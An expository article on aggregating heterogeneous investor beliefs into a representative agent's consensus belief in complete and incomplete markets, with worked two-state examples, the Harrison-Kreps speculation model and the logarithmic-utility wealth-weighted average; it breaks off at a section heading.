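# Representing a market of disagreeing investors by one agent with a consensus belief

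## Complete markets, subjective beliefs and the representative agent

A representative agent is a single imagined decision-maker who replaces everybody in a market. Economists choose the agent's tastes, belief and endowment so that the agent would choose not to trade at the actual market prices. They rely heavily on this device in finance and macroeconomics because it lets them solve one choice problem and get the prices from the solution, instead of solving a separate problem for each investor and then finding prices at which all the choices fit together. Zimper (2022), in *Belief aggregation for representative agent models*, quotes Robert Lucas's 1978 description of the agent as a "stand in" for a large number of identical consumers.

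Investors disagree about how likely various events are. Whether an economist can treat the prices they arrive at as the choice of one agent with a single "consensus" belief depends on the investors' attitudes to risk. If they all have logarithmic utility, the consensus belief is a weighted average of their individual beliefs. With most other utilities, the same calculation yields numbers that do not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities.

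### States, claims and prices

The standard setting goes back to work by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu in the 1950s. Exactly one of the possible states of the world will occur, and each state is a full description of everything that matters to the people concerned. Arrow and Debreu treated consumption in different states as different goods, so bread after a good harvest and bread after a failed one have separate prices. A state-contingent claim on state s pays one unit of consumption if s occurs and nothing otherwise. Its price today is the state price, q(s). A market is complete when investors can buy and sell consumption in every state separately.

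Stock exchanges do not list such claims, but combinations of ordinary assets can produce the same payoffs. Suppose there are two states, L and H, a bond that pays 1 in both, and a share that pays 1 in L and 3 in H. Buying the share and selling the bond yields nothing in L and 2 in H, the same as two claims on H. *Aggregation of Heterogenous Beliefs and Asset Pricing in Complete Financial Markets*, by Calvet, Grandmont and Lemaire, sets out the general case, in which it is enough to have as many assets as states, provided that no asset duplicates a combination of the others. Once the state prices are known, the price of any asset is its payoff in each state times that state's price, summed over the states. With q(L) = 0.3 and q(H) = 0.6, the bond must cost 0.9 and the share 2.1. Otherwise, somebody could make a riskless profit by trading the asset against the claims.

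Two states and two investors are enough for a disagreement. Investor A owns one unit of consumption in L and nothing in H, and investor B owns one unit in H and nothing in L. The aggregate endowment e(s), the total available in state s, is therefore 1 in both states. Nothing is at risk for the two of them taken together, though each of them alone faces ruin in one state. They also differ in their beliefs:

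| | Owns in L | Owns in H | Probability of L | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | |

A and B have two reasons to trade. Each wants insurance against the state in which he or she owns nothing, and each thinks the other has the odds wrong.

### How A and B can disagree

The theory of consensus beliefs generally assumes that A and B have the same evidence but started with different priors. Different evidence could also explain the last two columns.

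The distinction matters because disagreement that comes from private information tends to disappear when people talk. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved this for two people with a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before either learns anything. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end), those probabilities must be equal. In Aumann's example, two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

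Private information is also a weak motive for trade. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed that after a round of trading on complete competitive markets, new private information gives traders no incentive to trade again, because an offer to sell suggests that the seller knows something the buyer doesn't.

None of this applies to A and B if their priors differ. B can hear that A assigns H a probability of 1/2 and learn nothing about H, because B attributes that number to A's prior. They learn nothing from prices either. They can agree to disagree and keep betting against each other even though each knows the other's opinion.

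Scholars have long disputed whether reasonable people can disagree in this way. John Harsanyi held that people given exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily", though he allowed that each might suspect the other of systematic bias. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that utility functions are personal but resist saying the same of probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility derives both for each person separately. Hanson (2006) describes the dispute as still open, with Aumann by then in favor of common priors.

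A more practical objection is that shared experience should gradually remove differences in belief. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, point out that the results behind this objection concern people who are certain how to interpret the signals they receive. The paper studies people who are uncertain, which seems much closer to the position of investors reading an earnings report. In any case, the aggregation problem arises whenever investors act on different probabilities, whether or not their disagreement is reasonable.

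There is also a technical reason to prefer this assumption. Brown and Rogers (2008), in *Diverse Beliefs*, give every investor the same information but a different probability measure. They find this far easier to work with than a private-information model, in which investors have different information but the same probability measure. They also prove, for a model with one asset, many investors and a finite number of dates, that differing beliefs can reproduce the joint statistical behaviour of prices, holdings and consumption in any private-information equilibrium. To do this, they suppose that every investor sees all the private signals but regards everyone else's as noise.

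### What each investor chooses

Investor i assigns probability p_i(s) to state s and ranks consumption plans by expected utility, the sum over states of p_i(s)u_i(c_i(s)), where c_i(s) is what i consumes in state s. The function u_i gives i's satisfaction from consumption, which rises with consumption at a diminishing rate. The plan i chooses must cost no more than i's wealth, which is the market value of i's endowment. In the example, A's wealth is q(L) and B's is q(H).

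A competitive equilibrium consists of state prices and a consumption plan for each investor. Each plan must be the best its owner can afford, judged by the owner's own probabilities, and the plans must add up to the aggregate endowment in every state. Investors take prices as given, which is more plausible if A and B each stand for a large group. Only relative prices matter, because doubling every q(s) doubles both what investors can spend and what their plans cost. For A and B, the only price to solve for is therefore the ratio q(H)/q(L).

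An investor who has chosen well, and who consumes something in every state, satisfies a first-order condition:

p_i(s) u_i′(c_i(s)) = λ_i q(s), for every state s.

An extra unit of wealth buys 1/q(s) units of consumption in state s. Each unit adds marginal utility u_i′(c_i(s)) if s occurs, and investor i assigns s probability p_i(s). The expected gain from spending the extra wealth on state s is therefore p_i(s)u_i′(c_i(s))/q(s). If this gain were larger for H than for L, the investor would sell claims on L and buy claims on H, which would close the gap because marginal utility falls as consumption rises. At the best plan, the gain is the same in every state. This common value, λ_i, is the expected utility investor i gets from one more unit of wealth. Other things equal, λ_i is lower for richer investors.

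The condition already ties A and B together. Dividing it for H by the same condition for L gives

q(H)/q(L) = [p_i(H)/p_i(L)] × [u_i′(c_i(H))/u_i′(c_i(L))].

Both investors face the same price ratio on the left. A's odds on H are 1 to 1 and B's are 3 to 1, so B's ratio of marginal utilities must be a third of A's. B achieves this by consuming relatively more in H. This holds for any pair of utility functions and can be shown without solving for prices.

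The same equation shows why every investor must give every state a positive probability. If B were certain of H, then p_B(L) would be zero, so the left side of B's condition for L would be zero but the right side would not. *Non-Equivalent Beliefs and Subjective Equilibrium Bubbles* (Larsson, 2018) explains this in economic terms. An investor who thinks a downturn impossible would want to sell unlimited insurance against it at any positive price. Larsson then shows that this argument fails when investors trade continuously and have to stay solvent along the way, because interim losses limit how much insurance anyone can sell. Equilibrium can then exist, but the overconfident seller goes bankrupt if the downturn comes, and investors can disagree about whether an asset's price is a bubble. Models of consensus belief exclude these cases by assuming that all investors agree on what is possible.

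### Measuring attitudes to risk

Diminishing marginal utility makes an investor risk-averse, meaning that he or she prefers the average outcome of a gamble to the gamble itself. Risk tolerance, T(c) = −u′(c)/u″(c), is the useful measure here. Its reciprocal is absolute risk aversion, and consumption divided by T(c) is relative risk aversion, γ. To avoid a small fair gamble, an investor will give up roughly the gamble's variance divided by twice T(c). An investor with logarithmic utility and a consumption of 1 has T = 1, and would give up about half of one per cent of consumption to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers it by 10 per cent. With γ = 2, the amount doubles to one per cent.

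Risk tolerance also measures how hard an investor bets on an opinion. Suppose i comes to think state s one per cent more likely than before (a rise from 0.500 to 0.505, say), and hold q(s) and λ_i fixed. The first-order condition then requires marginal utility in that state to fall by one per cent, and this takes an increase in consumption of T(c)/100. Tolerant investors make large bets on small differences of opinion. How tolerance changes with consumption therefore affects how disagreement feeds into prices, and the slope of T, written η, recurs throughout the theory. Three families of utility cover most of the ground:

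| Family | Utility u(c) | Risk tolerance T(c) | Slope η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln c | c | 1 |
| Constant relative risk aversion | c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), for γ ≠ 1 | c/γ | 1/γ |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | −e^(−αc) | 1/α | 0 |

An investor with constant relative risk aversion, whether rich or poor, would give up the same fraction of consumption to avoid a gamble on a given fraction of it. The logarithmic investor is the case γ = 1. With constant absolute risk aversion, a millionaire and a pauper would pay the same amount to avoid a coin toss for ten dollars. These preferences all belong to a wider class in which risk tolerance is linear in consumption, T(c) = θ + ηc. Calvet and colleagues note that the literature usually regards tolerance that rises with consumption as the realistic case. Under constant relative risk aversion, including the logarithmic case, marginal utility grows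 without bound as consumption approaches zero, so investors never choose to consume nothing in a state they think possible. Under constant absolute risk aversion they might, so one has to check for it.

### Negishi's planner

The usual way to build a representative agent comes from Takashi Negishi's 1960 work. Suppose for now that all investors share one belief, p(s). A planner divides the aggregate endowment among them in every state to maximize a weighted sum of their expected utilities, where investor i has weight 1/λ_i and λ_i comes from the market equilibrium. The planner's best division equalizes p(s)u_i′(c_i(s))/λ_i across investors in each state. By the first-order condition, that quantity equals q(s) for every investor in equilibrium, so the planner chooses the same division as the market.

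The next step is where the representative agent appears. Because p(s) multiplies every investor's term in state s, it has no effect on how the planner should split a given total. The planner solves the same problem in every state: divide e units so as to maximize the sum of u_i(c_i)/λ_i. Call the maximized sum U(e). An extra unit of the total is worth the same to the planner whoever receives it, so U′(e) = u_i′(c_i)/λ_i for every i, and the first-order condition becomes

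q(s) = p(s) U′(e(s)).

This is the condition under which an agent with utility U, belief p and the whole aggregate endowment would not want to trade. Each price equals the shared probability times the representative agent's marginal utility.

In a simple example, one investor has logarithmic utility and the other has γ = 2, with λ = 1 for both. Their marginal utilities are equal when the logarithmic investor consumes the square of what the other does. A total of 2 splits into 1 and 1. A total of 6 gives 4 to the logarithmic investor and 2 to the more cautious one, and a total of 3/4 gives them 1/4 and 1/2. The more cautious investor gets a smaller share in good states and a larger share in bad ones. U′ is 1, 1/4 and 4 at totals of 2, 6 and 3/4, so consumption in the worst state costs sixteen times as much, per unit of probability, as in the best. The representative's risk tolerance is the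 sum of the two investors' tolerances at each split, and the same rule holds for any number of investors.

If A and B agreed on the probabilities, the price ratio would equal the odds whatever their utilities, because the total is 1 in both states and U′ is therefore the same in both. They would also insure each other completely, each consuming the same amount in either state. If both gave H a probability of 1/2, the two claims would cost the same, and each investor would consume 1/2 in both states. If both gave it 3/4, a claim on H would cost three times as much as a claim on L, so B would be three times as rich as A, and B would consume 3/4 and A 1/4 in both states.

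### Where the construction breaks

When A and B keep their own beliefs, their equilibrium is still efficient if each investor's expected utility is computed with that investor's own probabilities, and a planner with weights 1/λ_i who computes it this way would still choose it. But the probabilities no longer factor out. In state s the planner maximizes the sum of [p_i(s)/λ_i]u_i(c_i), so the investors' relative weights now depend on the state. A's weight is 1/(2λ_A) in both states, while B's is 1/(4λ_B) in L and 3/(4λ_B) in H. B's weight relative to A's is therefore three times as large in H as in L.

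The maximized sum is therefore a different function in each state, U_L(e) in L and U_H(e) in H. If B is more tolerant of risk than A, the planner's utility can be more tolerant in H than in L because B has a larger weight there. Basak's *Asset Prices with Heterogeneous Beliefs* uses such an agent, a representative investor whose weights on individuals are random. Calvet and colleagues write that the textbook version "fails flatly" as soon as beliefs differ at all.

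Prices still equal marginal utilities, since q(s) is the slope of U_s at the aggregate endowment, but the agent's preferences no longer separate into a belief and a taste. For any positive probabilities π(s), one can write U_s(e) as π(s) times U_s(e)/π(s) and call the second factor the agent's utility in state s. Price data cannot be used to choose between these beliefs. To single out one, the economist has to require that the agent's utility be the same function in every state, and whether that is possible depends on the investors' own utilities.

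## What it takes for one agent to represent a market

If the agent only has to match the prices of a single equilibrium, requiring it to have the same utility function in every state barely restricts its belief. The no-trade test is useful for computing prices, but almost any agent can pass it.

### Matching the prices of one equilibrium

Choose any utility function u* for the agent, as long as it is smooth, increasing and strictly concave. The agent will not trade if π(s)u*′(e(s)) is the same multiple of q(s) in every state. Solving for the belief gives

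π(s) = [q(s)/u*′(e(s))] ÷ [the sum of q(k)/u*′(e(k)) over all states k].

Every term is positive and the division makes them sum to one, so π is a probability. Zimper points out that this works even when the investors' utilities differ, and u* need not resemble any of them. The investors' own beliefs affect π only through the prices.

Suppose that claims on L and H cost the same, and that the aggregate endowment is 1 in L and 2 in H. These agents would all be content to hold it:

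| Agent's utility | u*′(1)/u*′(2) | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (the limiting case) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 2/3 |
| γ = 2 | 4 | 4/5 |
| γ = 3 | 8 | 8/9 |

A risk-averse agent who already owns twice as much in H as in the other state gains less from another unit there. If claims on the two states still cost the same, the agent must think H more likely, and a more risk-averse agent must give it a higher probability. Someone who sees only these prices cannot tell a risk-averse agent who thinks H more likely from a risk-neutral agent who thinks the odds are even. But the prices do rule out a risk-averse agent who holds this endowment and gives H a probability below 1/2.

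In the economy of A and B, the aggregate endowment is 1 in both states, so u*′ cancels and the agent's odds on H must equal the price ratio. If a claim on H costs twice as much as a claim on L, every such agent gives H a probability of 2/3. Prices determine this probability, but that doesn't show it is a sensible summary of what A and B think.

More observations would separate the agents in the table. If the endowment in H rises from 2 to 4 and each agent keeps the belief shown, the price of H relative to L stays at 1 for the risk-neutral agent but falls to 1/2 for the logarithmic agent and to 1/4 for the agent with γ = 2. Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017), in *The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand*, give conditions under which an investor's demand for assets, observed as prices and wealth vary, identifies both the belief and the attitude to risk. Their result does not require complete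 markets, and a small range of variation is enough. An earlier discussion paper, Kübler and Polemarchakis (1999), similarly finds that the way equilibrium prices depend on endowments identifies the preferences and beliefs of the individuals in an economy.

Both results concern real investors, whose beliefs stay the same while their circumstances change. An imaginary agent's belief π is computed to fit one equilibrium, so the formula may return a different π if the endowments change.

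### Preserving each investor's valuations

Calvet and colleagues take a more demanding approach. They imagine a second economy in which the same investors, with the same utilities, share the belief π. Their first condition is that the original prices must still be equilibrium prices in this economy.

This condition is also too easy to satisfy. They prove that for any positive aggregate endowment, and any division of its value among the investors, exactly one common belief supports the original prices. Take the earlier pair of investors, one logarithmic and one with γ = 2. Let claims on L and H each cost 1, and let the aggregate endowment be 2 in L and 6 in H. If the logarithmic investor has wealth of 5 and the other has 3, the common probability of H must be 4/5. The first then consumes 1 in L and 4 in H, and the second consumes 1 and 2. At the same prices, the probability is close to 3/4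 if nearly all the wealth belongs to the logarithmic investor, and close to 9/10 if nearly all of it belongs to the other.

The second condition removes most of this freedom. Every investor must place the same marginal value on each asset in both economies, using his or her own probabilities in the original one and π in the imagined one. Writing c_i° for consumption in the imagined economy, this means

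p_i(s) u_i′(c_i(s)) = π(s) u_i′(c_i°(s)), for every investor i and state s.

Because the prices are the same, the condition holds exactly when each λ_i, the value to investor i of one more unit of wealth, stays at its original level. Wealth in the imagined economy must therefore take values that keep each λ_i unchanged.

The main attraction of the condition is that investors who are optimistic about a state relative to the consensus hold more claims on it than they would under the common belief, and pessimists hold fewer. If investor i's probability for state s, p_i(s), exceeds the consensus probability π(s), then u_i′(c_i(s)) must be the smaller of the two marginal utilities, so i consumes more in s than under the common belief. Without this monotonicity, an economist could not attribute departures from the consensus portfolio to departures from the consensus belief.

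Conversely, monotonicity nearly implies the condition. Suppose A has logarithmic utility and wealth 1, a claim on L costs 1, and a claim on H costs 2. A thinks the two states are equally likely, while the common belief gives H a probability of 2/3. A logarithmic investor spends on each state a fraction of wealth equal to the probability the investor assigns to it, so A buys 1/2 unit of consumption in L and 1/4 in H. Under the common belief and with wealth w, A would consume w/3 in both states. Keeping λ_A unchanged requires w = 1. Monotonicity requires only that w/3 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, so any w between 3/4 and 3/2 satisfies it.

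That range runs from 3/4 to 3/2, which are A's probabilities for H and L divided by the common ones. With many states and beliefs that vary smoothly across them, this ratio will be just below one in some states and just above one in others. If the ratios nearest to one were 0.99 and 1.01, w would have to be within one per cent of 1. Calvet and colleagues therefore treat the two requirements as practically equivalent. *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2026) follows Elyès Jouini and Clotilde Napp in describing the equivalence as exact, but A's case shows that this is slightly too strong when there are only a few states.

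The third condition is that if investors already share a belief, the procedure must return that belief. The imagined endowment must therefore have the same proportions across states as the actual one. Suppose that everybody has logarithmic utility and believes H has a probability of 2/3, and that the totals are 2 in H and 1 in the other state, so the two claims cost the same. An economist who imagined equal totals in the two states would get back a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

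The aggregate endowment need not stay the same size. The second condition imposes one equation per investor, but individual wealth levels must add up to the value of the aggregate endowment, so one fewer of them can be chosen freely. Calvet and colleagues add the missing unknown by letting the whole endowment grow or shrink by a common factor, the adjustment coefficient. They then prove that the three conditions determine a unique belief, adjustment coefficient and distribution of wealth.

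Uniqueness follows from comparing two different candidate beliefs with every λ_i held fixed. Since both sum to one, the second must be higher than the first in some state and lower in another. Moving from the first belief to the second makes everyone consume more in the state where it is higher and less in the state where it is lower, so total consumption can no longer have the right proportions.

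Norman's version of the first condition also requires investors to make the same trades as before. This adds little, because one can choose the imagined endowments to fit. In the example, A sells half a claim on L and buys a quarter of a claim on H, and should hold 1/3 in each state under the common belief. These trades lead to those holdings if A starts with 5/6 in L and 1/12 in H. In other cases the required endowments can be negative, which Norman accepts because they don't affect the representative agent.

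An agent built from the imagined economy by Negishi's method matches prices. Once each investor's utility is suitably scaled, the agent and all the investors also agree on the marginal value of every asset, each using the relevant belief. This agreement is a much better reason than matching prices to call the agent representative.

### When the total changes

These conditions still concern only one equilibrium. To work out how a bad harvest would affect prices, an economist needs a consensus belief that stays the same when the aggregate endowment changes.

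We can isolate this requirement by holding the planner's weights 1/λ_i fixed and varying only the total e to be divided. The planner's marginal utility is U_L′(e) in state L and U_H′(e) in state H. A belief that does not depend on e exists only if the ratio U_H′(e)/U_L′(e) is the same at every e, and that ratio is then the odds on H.

The planner's odds on H often depend on the total to be divided. For example, suppose A has logarithmic utility, B has γ = 2, and both keep their original beliefs. With λ_A = 1/2 and λ_B = 1/4, A has a weight of 1 in both states, while B has a weight of 1 in L and 3 in H. If there are 6 units to divide, the planner gives A 4 and B 2 in L, but 3 each in H. The planner's marginal utility is 1/4 in L and 1/3 in H, so the odds on H are 4 to 3. With only 2 units, the odds are about 1.6 to 1. They approach B's 3 to 1 as the total shrinks, and A's even odds as it grows.

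This happens because B, the more cautious investor, gets the larger share when the total is small. One could still choose a belief that fits any given total, but price forecasts based on it would be wrong at other totals.

### When wealth changes hands

In an actual market, the weights also change. If wealth passes from A to B, B's weight rises, and the consensus belief can shift towards B's opinion even though nobody has changed their mind.

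*Necessary Conditions for Aggregation in Securities Markets* (1978) explains why this is awkward even for someone with no interest in redistribution. Investors start with securities whose value depends on the prices the model is meant to explain. In the example, A's wealth is q(L). If the consensus belief depends on investors' wealth, an economist needs prices to compute the belief and the belief to compute prices, and so has to solve for everything at once. The article credits Mark Rubinstein with conditions, published in 1974, under which one can construct a "composite" investor from the beliefs and tastes of all investors without knowing who owns which securities.

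The general problem goes back to W. M. Gorman's 1953 work on aggregating consumers. Gorman's approach requires total demand, at any prices, to depend on total wealth and not on its distribution. This can hold only if everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Price matching involves only one set of prices and one distribution of wealth, so it can succeed where demand aggregation fails. Demand aggregation is the stronger property, and Zimper notes that it lets economists judge whether a policy is efficient separately from who gains.

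Logarithmic investors with a shared belief pass Gorman's test because they all divide an extra dollar among the states in proportion to the same probabilities. If their beliefs differ, they fail it, since A would spend half of the extra dollar on claims on H and B would spend three quarters. Logarithmic utility therefore gives the simplest consensus belief, but that consensus depends on wealth.

Under constant absolute risk aversion, by contrast, an investor's beliefs affect his or her bets but not the use of extra wealth. An extra dollar always buys the same number of claims on every state, in effect a riskless bond. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, study investors of this kind betting on a single event. The market price is a normalized geometric mean of their probabilities, with each investor weighted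 in proportion to risk tolerance. Wealth does not appear in the formula, so moving money between investors does not change the price, at least while nobody is pushed to zero consumption.

Polemarchakis and co-authors describe most results on demand aggregation as negative. They list two exceptions, both involving homothetic preferences, which means that at given prices a consumer buys goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor. In the first, everyone has essentially the same preferences. In the second, preferences differ but each person's share of total income is fixed regardless of prices. Logarithmic investors who disagree fit the second exception if each owns a fixed fraction of the aggregate endowment, because price changes then leave their relative wealth unchanged. A and B do not fit it, because they own claims on different states.

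*Necessary and sufficient conditions on Gorman aggregation in securities markets* (2012) shows that Gorman aggregation does not require risk tolerance to be linear in consumption with the same slope η for everyone, as economists have often assumed. For investors with divergent beliefs, it derives the exact condition under which total demand is independent of the distribution of wealth, and another under which prices are independent of it.

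### Fewer assets than states

Everything so far has relied on complete markets, where state prices make it possible to solve for the agent's belief one state at a time. Zimper considers a market with at least three states in which investors can trade only two assets. Their trading produces one relative price, which gives one equation for the agent's belief. A belief over three or more states has at least two free numbers, so one equation cannot determine it.

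Suppose the states are L, M and H, and total consumption is the same in all of them, so risk aversion plays no part in the agent's valuations. A bond pays 1 in every state, and a share pays 0 in L, 1 in M and 2 in H. If the share and the bond cost the same, the agent must expect the share to pay 1 on average. This holds whenever the agent considers L and H equally likely, whether it assigns 1/3 to each state or 1/10 to L, 8/10 to M and 1/10 to H.

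If the share is replaced with an asset that pays 1 in M and nothing otherwise, and this asset costs half as much as the bond, the agent's probability of M must be 1/2, but the other half can be divided between L and H in any way. The beliefs consistent with prices therefore depend on which assets exist. Zimper concludes that an aggregation formula for incomplete markets would have to be different for each set of assets and would usually permit a range of beliefs.

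In a complete market, all investors put the same marginal value on a claim on any state. When assets are missing, trade equalizes only their valuations of the assets that exist. Two investors can then agree on the price of the share but put quite different values on a claim on L that neither can buy, and no representative agent can match both valuations. Calvet and colleagues worded their conditions in terms of assets, hoping that someone could extend them to incomplete markets, but there the conditions could at most preserve valuations of what investors can trade.

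Investors can reach an efficient allocation even when some assets are missing. *Aggregation, Efficiency and Mutual Fund Separation in Incomplete Markets* distinguishes this property, called effective completeness, from demand aggregation. Effective completeness follows if all investors are content to hold mixtures of the same few funds. It does not follow from demand aggregation, so investors may leave worthwhile trades unmade even in a market where demand aggregates.

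### A ban on short sales

When trading is restricted, an asset's market price can differ from every investor's estimate of what the asset will pay. The classic example is Harrison and Kreps (1978), *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*. A single stock pays a dividend of either 0 or 1 each period. Two classes of investor trade it. Each is risk-neutral, is rich enough to buy all the shares, and values a dollar next period at 75 cents today. They have the same information but disagree about what the latest dividend implies about the next one. Nobody may sell short, that is, borrow shares and sell them.

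| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1's probability of a dividend next period | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Class 2's probability of a dividend next period | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Value to class 1 if held forever | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Value to class 2 if held forever | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| Equilibrium price | 1.85 | 2.08 |

Class 2 puts the higher value on the dividend stream in both situations: 1.45 after a period without a dividend and 1.91 after a period with one. If the stock traded at these prices, members of class 1 could buy it at 1.45 after a period without a dividend, wait to collect a dividend, and then sell to class 2 for 1.91. They value this plan at 1.75, so they bid the price up to at least that. Class 2 can then buy after a dividend, knowing that it will be able to sell to class 1 for 1.75 when the dividends stop, which makes the stock worth at least 2.03 to class 2. This higher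 resale price raises what class 1 will pay.

The process converges. In equilibrium, the price in each situation equals the highest value that either class puts on next period's dividend plus next period's price:

p = 0.75 × the larger of the two classes' expectations of (next dividend + next price).

The stock's price is 24/13, or 1.85, after no dividend and 27/13, or 2.08, after a dividend. (The original article has 2.04 for the second figure; QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Bubbles* has the correct value.) Both prices exceed what any investor would pay for the stock if they had to keep it. Investors are willing to pay more because they can resell it, which Harrison and Kreps call speculative behaviour. The whole supply changes hands every time the dividend switches from 0 to 1 or back.

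A single agent can still match these prices. QuantEcon constructs an investor who always holds the more optimistic of the two opinions, giving a dividend a probability of 1/2 after a period without one and 3/4 after a period with one. If this investor were alone in the market, holding the stock forever would be worth 1.85 or 2.08. The investor's belief is more optimistic than either class's, rather than a compromise between them. Over the long run, the investor expects dividends in 67 per cent of periods, while class 1 expects them in about 43 per cent and class 2 in about 57 per cent.

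The consensus belief also depends on how much money each class of investor has. QuantEcon considers a case where neither class has enough to hold all the shares, so the price must fall until the more pessimistic class is willing to own some. The price is then 1 in both situations, and the matching belief is that dividends come in a third of all periods. This is half the agent's previous long-run forecast, even though neither class has changed its opinion about dividends.

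QuantEcon gives the same price of 1 for a market with short sales. This is less convincing, because risk-neutral investors with unlimited wealth would then want to make unlimited bets against each other. Harrison and Kreps ban short sales to prevent that. Without the ban, they expect risk aversion to stop the betting. Investors would take opposite positions until the risk they bore made their "marginal beliefs" agree. In complete markets this happens state by state, so investors who have made their initial trades have no reason to pay extra for the right to trade again, and speculation of the Harrison–Kreps kind disappears.

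## Why logarithmic utility produces a consensus belief

In a complete market, investors with logarithmic utility divide their wealth among claims on the different states in proportion to the probabilities they assign to those states, whatever the claims cost. The consensus belief comes from adding up this spending across investors.

### From spending to prices

The marginal utility of ln c is 1/c, so investor i's first-order condition is p_i(s)/c_i(s) = λ_i q(s). Rearranging it gives

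q(s)c_i(s) = p_i(s)/λ_i.

The left side is the amount i spends on state s. Over all states, this spending must add up to i's wealth, W_i. The probabilities on the right add up to one, so W_i = 1/λ_i, and therefore

q(s)c_i(s) = p_i(s)W_i.

At a given level of wealth, investor i buys half as many units of a claim when its price doubles. A higher price gives any investor a reason to shift consumption to cheaper states, but it also makes each unit they still buy more expensive. With logarithmic utility, these two effects on spending cancel exactly.

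The investors' consumption in state s must add up to e(s), so adding the last equation over all investors gives q(s)e(s) on the left and the sum of W_i p_i(s) on the right. Let W be the total wealth in the market and w_i = W_i/W be investor i's share of it. Dividing by W gives

q(s)e(s)/W = Σ_i w_i p_i(s) = π(s).

Suppose one logarithmic investor, who owns the whole endowment and holds the belief π, replaces everybody. This investor has wealth W and spends π(s)W on state s, which buys π(s)W/q(s) = e(s) units. The investor already owns that amount in every state and so does not trade.

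The consensus belief π is a probability without any adjustment, because each investor's probabilities sum to one and π averages them using wealth shares that also sum to one. The left side of the equation, q(s)e(s)/W, is the fraction of the market's total value that comes from claims on state s, and these fractions must also sum to one. An economist who knew that all investors had logarithmic utility could therefore calculate π from prices and the aggregate endowment, without knowing any investor's beliefs.

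With logarithmic utility, the agent's belief is an average of the investors' own beliefs, so the consensus probability of any event lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that investors give it. Almost any agent can match a market's prices if given a suitable belief, but that belief need not be an average of the investors' beliefs.

### Prices and bets for A and B

Suppose A and B both have logarithmic utility. Let a claim on L cost 1 and a claim on H cost x. A owns one claim on L, so A's wealth is 1, and B's is x. A spends half of this wealth on L and B spends a quarter, and together they must pay for the one unit available:

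1/2 + x/4 = 1.

The solution is x = 2. A then spends 1/2 on H and B spends 3/2, for a total of 2, which equals the value of the one unit available in H. A has a third of the wealth and B has two thirds, so the formula gives π(H) = (1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(3/4) = 2/3. The odds are therefore 2 to 1, which matches the price ratio, as it should when the total available is the same in both states.

| | Share of wealth | Probability of H | Consumption in L | Consumption in H |
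|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Representative agent | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

We can split these holdings into insurance and a bet. If A and B both gave H a probability of 2/3, A would consume 1/3 in both states. A's actual holdings differ from this by a side bet in which B pays A 1/6 if L occurs and A pays B 1/12 if H occurs. A thinks the states are equally likely, so A expects to gain 1/24. B gives H a probability of 3/4, so B expects to gain 1/48. Someone who held the consensus belief would expect neither side to gain. A and B don't bet more because both are risk-averse.

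The same split works for any number of logarithmic investors. Replacing q(s) in the spending rule with its equilibrium value gives

c_i(s) = w_i e(s) × p_i(s)/π(s).

If everybody held the consensus belief, i would consume the first part, w_i e(s), which is a fixed fraction of the total in every state. The second part scales this up in states that i thinks more likely than the consensus does, and down in states that i thinks less likely. An investor who agrees with the consensus about every state holds a fraction of the whole market.

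This formula also shows why Calvet and colleagues' conditions are easy to meet here. The value of an extra unit of wealth to each investor has to stay the same under the common belief. For a logarithmic investor, that value is 1/W_i, which does not depend on beliefs, so the imagined economy can keep the original aggregate endowment and everyone's original wealth. In their terms, the adjustment coefficient is one.

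Investors' probabilities affect prices only through their wealth-weighted average. Rubinstein (2006), in *A History of the Theory of Investments*, illustrates this with two equally wealthy investors who give a state probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. If their opinions move apart to 0.1 and 0.7, the first cuts spending on the state by 20 per cent of his or her wealth and the second raises it by the same amount, so the price does not change. If the second investor were instead twice as rich as the first, the same shift in opinions would raise the consensus probability from 0.43 to 0.50, and the price would rise with it.

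### The same belief from the planner's problem

Negishi's planner gives investor i a weight of 1/λ_i, which for logarithmic investors is just wealth. Scaling all the weights by the same factor changes nothing, so we can use the wealth shares w_i. With e units to divide in state s, the planner maximizes the sum of w_i p_i(s) ln c_i. The best division makes w_i p_i(s)/c_i equal for everyone, so i receives the fraction

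h_i(s) = w_i p_i(s)/π(s)

of whatever there is. (This fraction has the form of Bayes's rule, with wealth in place of prior probability.) The fraction is the same whether the total is large or small. Since ln c_i = ln h_i(s) + ln e, the maximized sum in state s is

U_s(e) = π(s) ln e + Σ_i w_i p_i(s) ln h_i(s).

Adding up over the states gives total welfare of

Σ_s π(s) ln e(s) + K,

where K collects the terms in h_i(s). The first part is the expected utility of a logarithmic agent who has the belief π and consumes the whole endowment. K depends on the investors' beliefs and weights but not on the endowment, so it has no effect on marginal utility or prices, though it does matter for welfare.

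This separation of belief from taste fails when A is logarithmic and B has γ = 2. When both investors are logarithmic, each investor's share depends on the state but not on the size of the total. At the equilibrium weights, the planner splits 6 units equally between A and B in L, and gives A 1.5 and B 4.5 in H. The planner's marginal utility is 1/18 in L and 1/9 in H, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of H, and they would be the same if the total were 1 unit or 600.

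### How beliefs and endowments determine the weights

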